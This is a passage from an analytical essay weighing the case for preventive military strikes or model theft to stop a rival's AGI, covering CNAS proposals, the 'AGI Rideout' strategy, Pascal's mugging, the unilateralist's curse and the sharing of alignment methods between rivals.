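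Even an exercise on how to intervene could affect the risk of war. According to press accounts of an event in September 2026, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures, and warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. Such planning could make war less likely by showing officials that a strike would achieve little. It could also persuade China that the United States was preparing to attack.

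CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Bombing the leader's data centre gains the follower time, but stealing the leader's model could close the gap in capabilities, and the follower could keep the model. The leader would soon have a better one, so the follower might have to steal repeatedly, and it would need enough chips to run what it stole. But theft is much less likely than bombing to start a war, and great powers are used to spying on each other.

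Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course the technology takes, and to leave later governments as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new weapons that rivals' AI might produce. They based the idea on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

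This strategy would also give rivals less reason to launch preventive attacks on the United States, because bombing might delay American AI by, for example, two months instead of two years. But a more resilient AI industry is harder to stop for any reason, including a loss of control. China might also see protected American data centres as preparation for dominance. And Rideout depends on the United States being able to counter whatever a superior rival invented. That is most doubtful in the case the now-or-never argument describes, a rapid intelligence explosion in another country.

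### Small chances of an endless loss

A government that doubts several of the six premises might still argue that even a small chance of permanent dominance is too high, because the loss would never end. If the government doesn't discount the future at all, removing even the smallest chance outweighs any finite sacrifice.

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim hardly believes this, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Most people conclude that the calculation is flawed, though they disagree about how.

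Governments have reasoned similarly. According to a RAND study of preemptive and preventive attack, the United States changed its national security strategy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The war killed more than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

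One response to arguments from tiny chances is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a government that ignored many small dangers could eventually suffer from one of them. A threshold also doesn't help decide what to do about a 10% chance, which nobody would ignore. The objection from small probabilities therefore defeats only the fallback version of the now-or-never argument, which relies on tiny chances. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that all six premises hold does not need that version.

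Rendall and colleagues defend precaution against a different danger, the loss of control over AI. They think even someone who considers warnings about it "probably unfounded" would be foolish to ignore them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but they reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. A supporter of prevention could make the same argument about permanent dominance. But precaution supports an attack only if attacking is the cautious choice, which is rarely true of war with a nuclear power.

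Attacking and waiting both carry some chance of an endless loss, so the size of the loss may not matter. Suppose a government considers permanent dominance and nuclear destruction equally bad, and estimates a 10% chance of permanent dominance if it waits. An attack would halve that chance but carry a 6% chance of a nuclear war that destroyed the country. The total chance of an endless loss would then be almost 11%, so the government should wait, however large the loss is. If the attack would only postpone the dominance by five years, the 10% chance would remain, and the country would still run the 6% risk of destruction.

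Such estimates are very uncertain, and a government might in good faith reach the opposite result. If it thought the risk of nuclear war was only 1%, the attack in this example would lower the total risk from 10% to about 6%. The comparison shows that an endless loss on one side isn't enough to settle the matter, but it doesn't rule out prevention.

### When the rival reasons the same way

Both sides can make the now-or-never argument, and a state known to accept it becomes more dangerous to its rival, which gives the rival more reason to accept it too. Suppose each of two states would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that the other would attack or permanently dominate it. Each initially puts that chance at 15%, so neither attacks. Then one learns of the other's rule and estimates a further 10% chance that a false alarm will lead the other to attack. Its estimate of the total danger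 rises to 25%, so it attacks, even though neither side's AI has changed.

A defender of prevention could reply that a state that rejects the argument might still suffer a preventive attack by a rival that accepts it. This risk is a good reason to protect data centres and nuclear forces, because protection reduces what the rival could gain by striking first. It is a weaker reason to strike first, unless the rival is about to attack, in which case striking first would be preemptive rather than preventive.

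The problem grows with the number of states that might act. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse" as a danger in developing AI, because the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. The curse applies equally to stopping AI by force. If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they had to attack, the chance that at least one made this mistake would be about 41%.

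Prevention can also cause permanent harm without a nuclear war. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew its government eight years later. North Korean officials have since cited Libya and Iraq as reasons to keep their own weapons. A state whose AI programme was attacked could draw a similar lesson and hide its research, work faster and spend less time on safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for countries to cooperate on safety research, and an attack would probably make both problems worse. If the attacked state then lost control of a hurriedly built system, the attacker would have replaced the threat of a rival's dominance with a danger that it could not remove by defeating the rival.

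Shared dangers might also give rivals a reason to cooperate. Root extends a game in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues point to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This made an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely without making either country easier to attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries should share methods of aligning AI for the same reason, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. Sharing would not stop a rival from gaining a lead, but the rival would keep any safety method it learned, whereas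 a bombed data centre would have to be destroyed again two years later.
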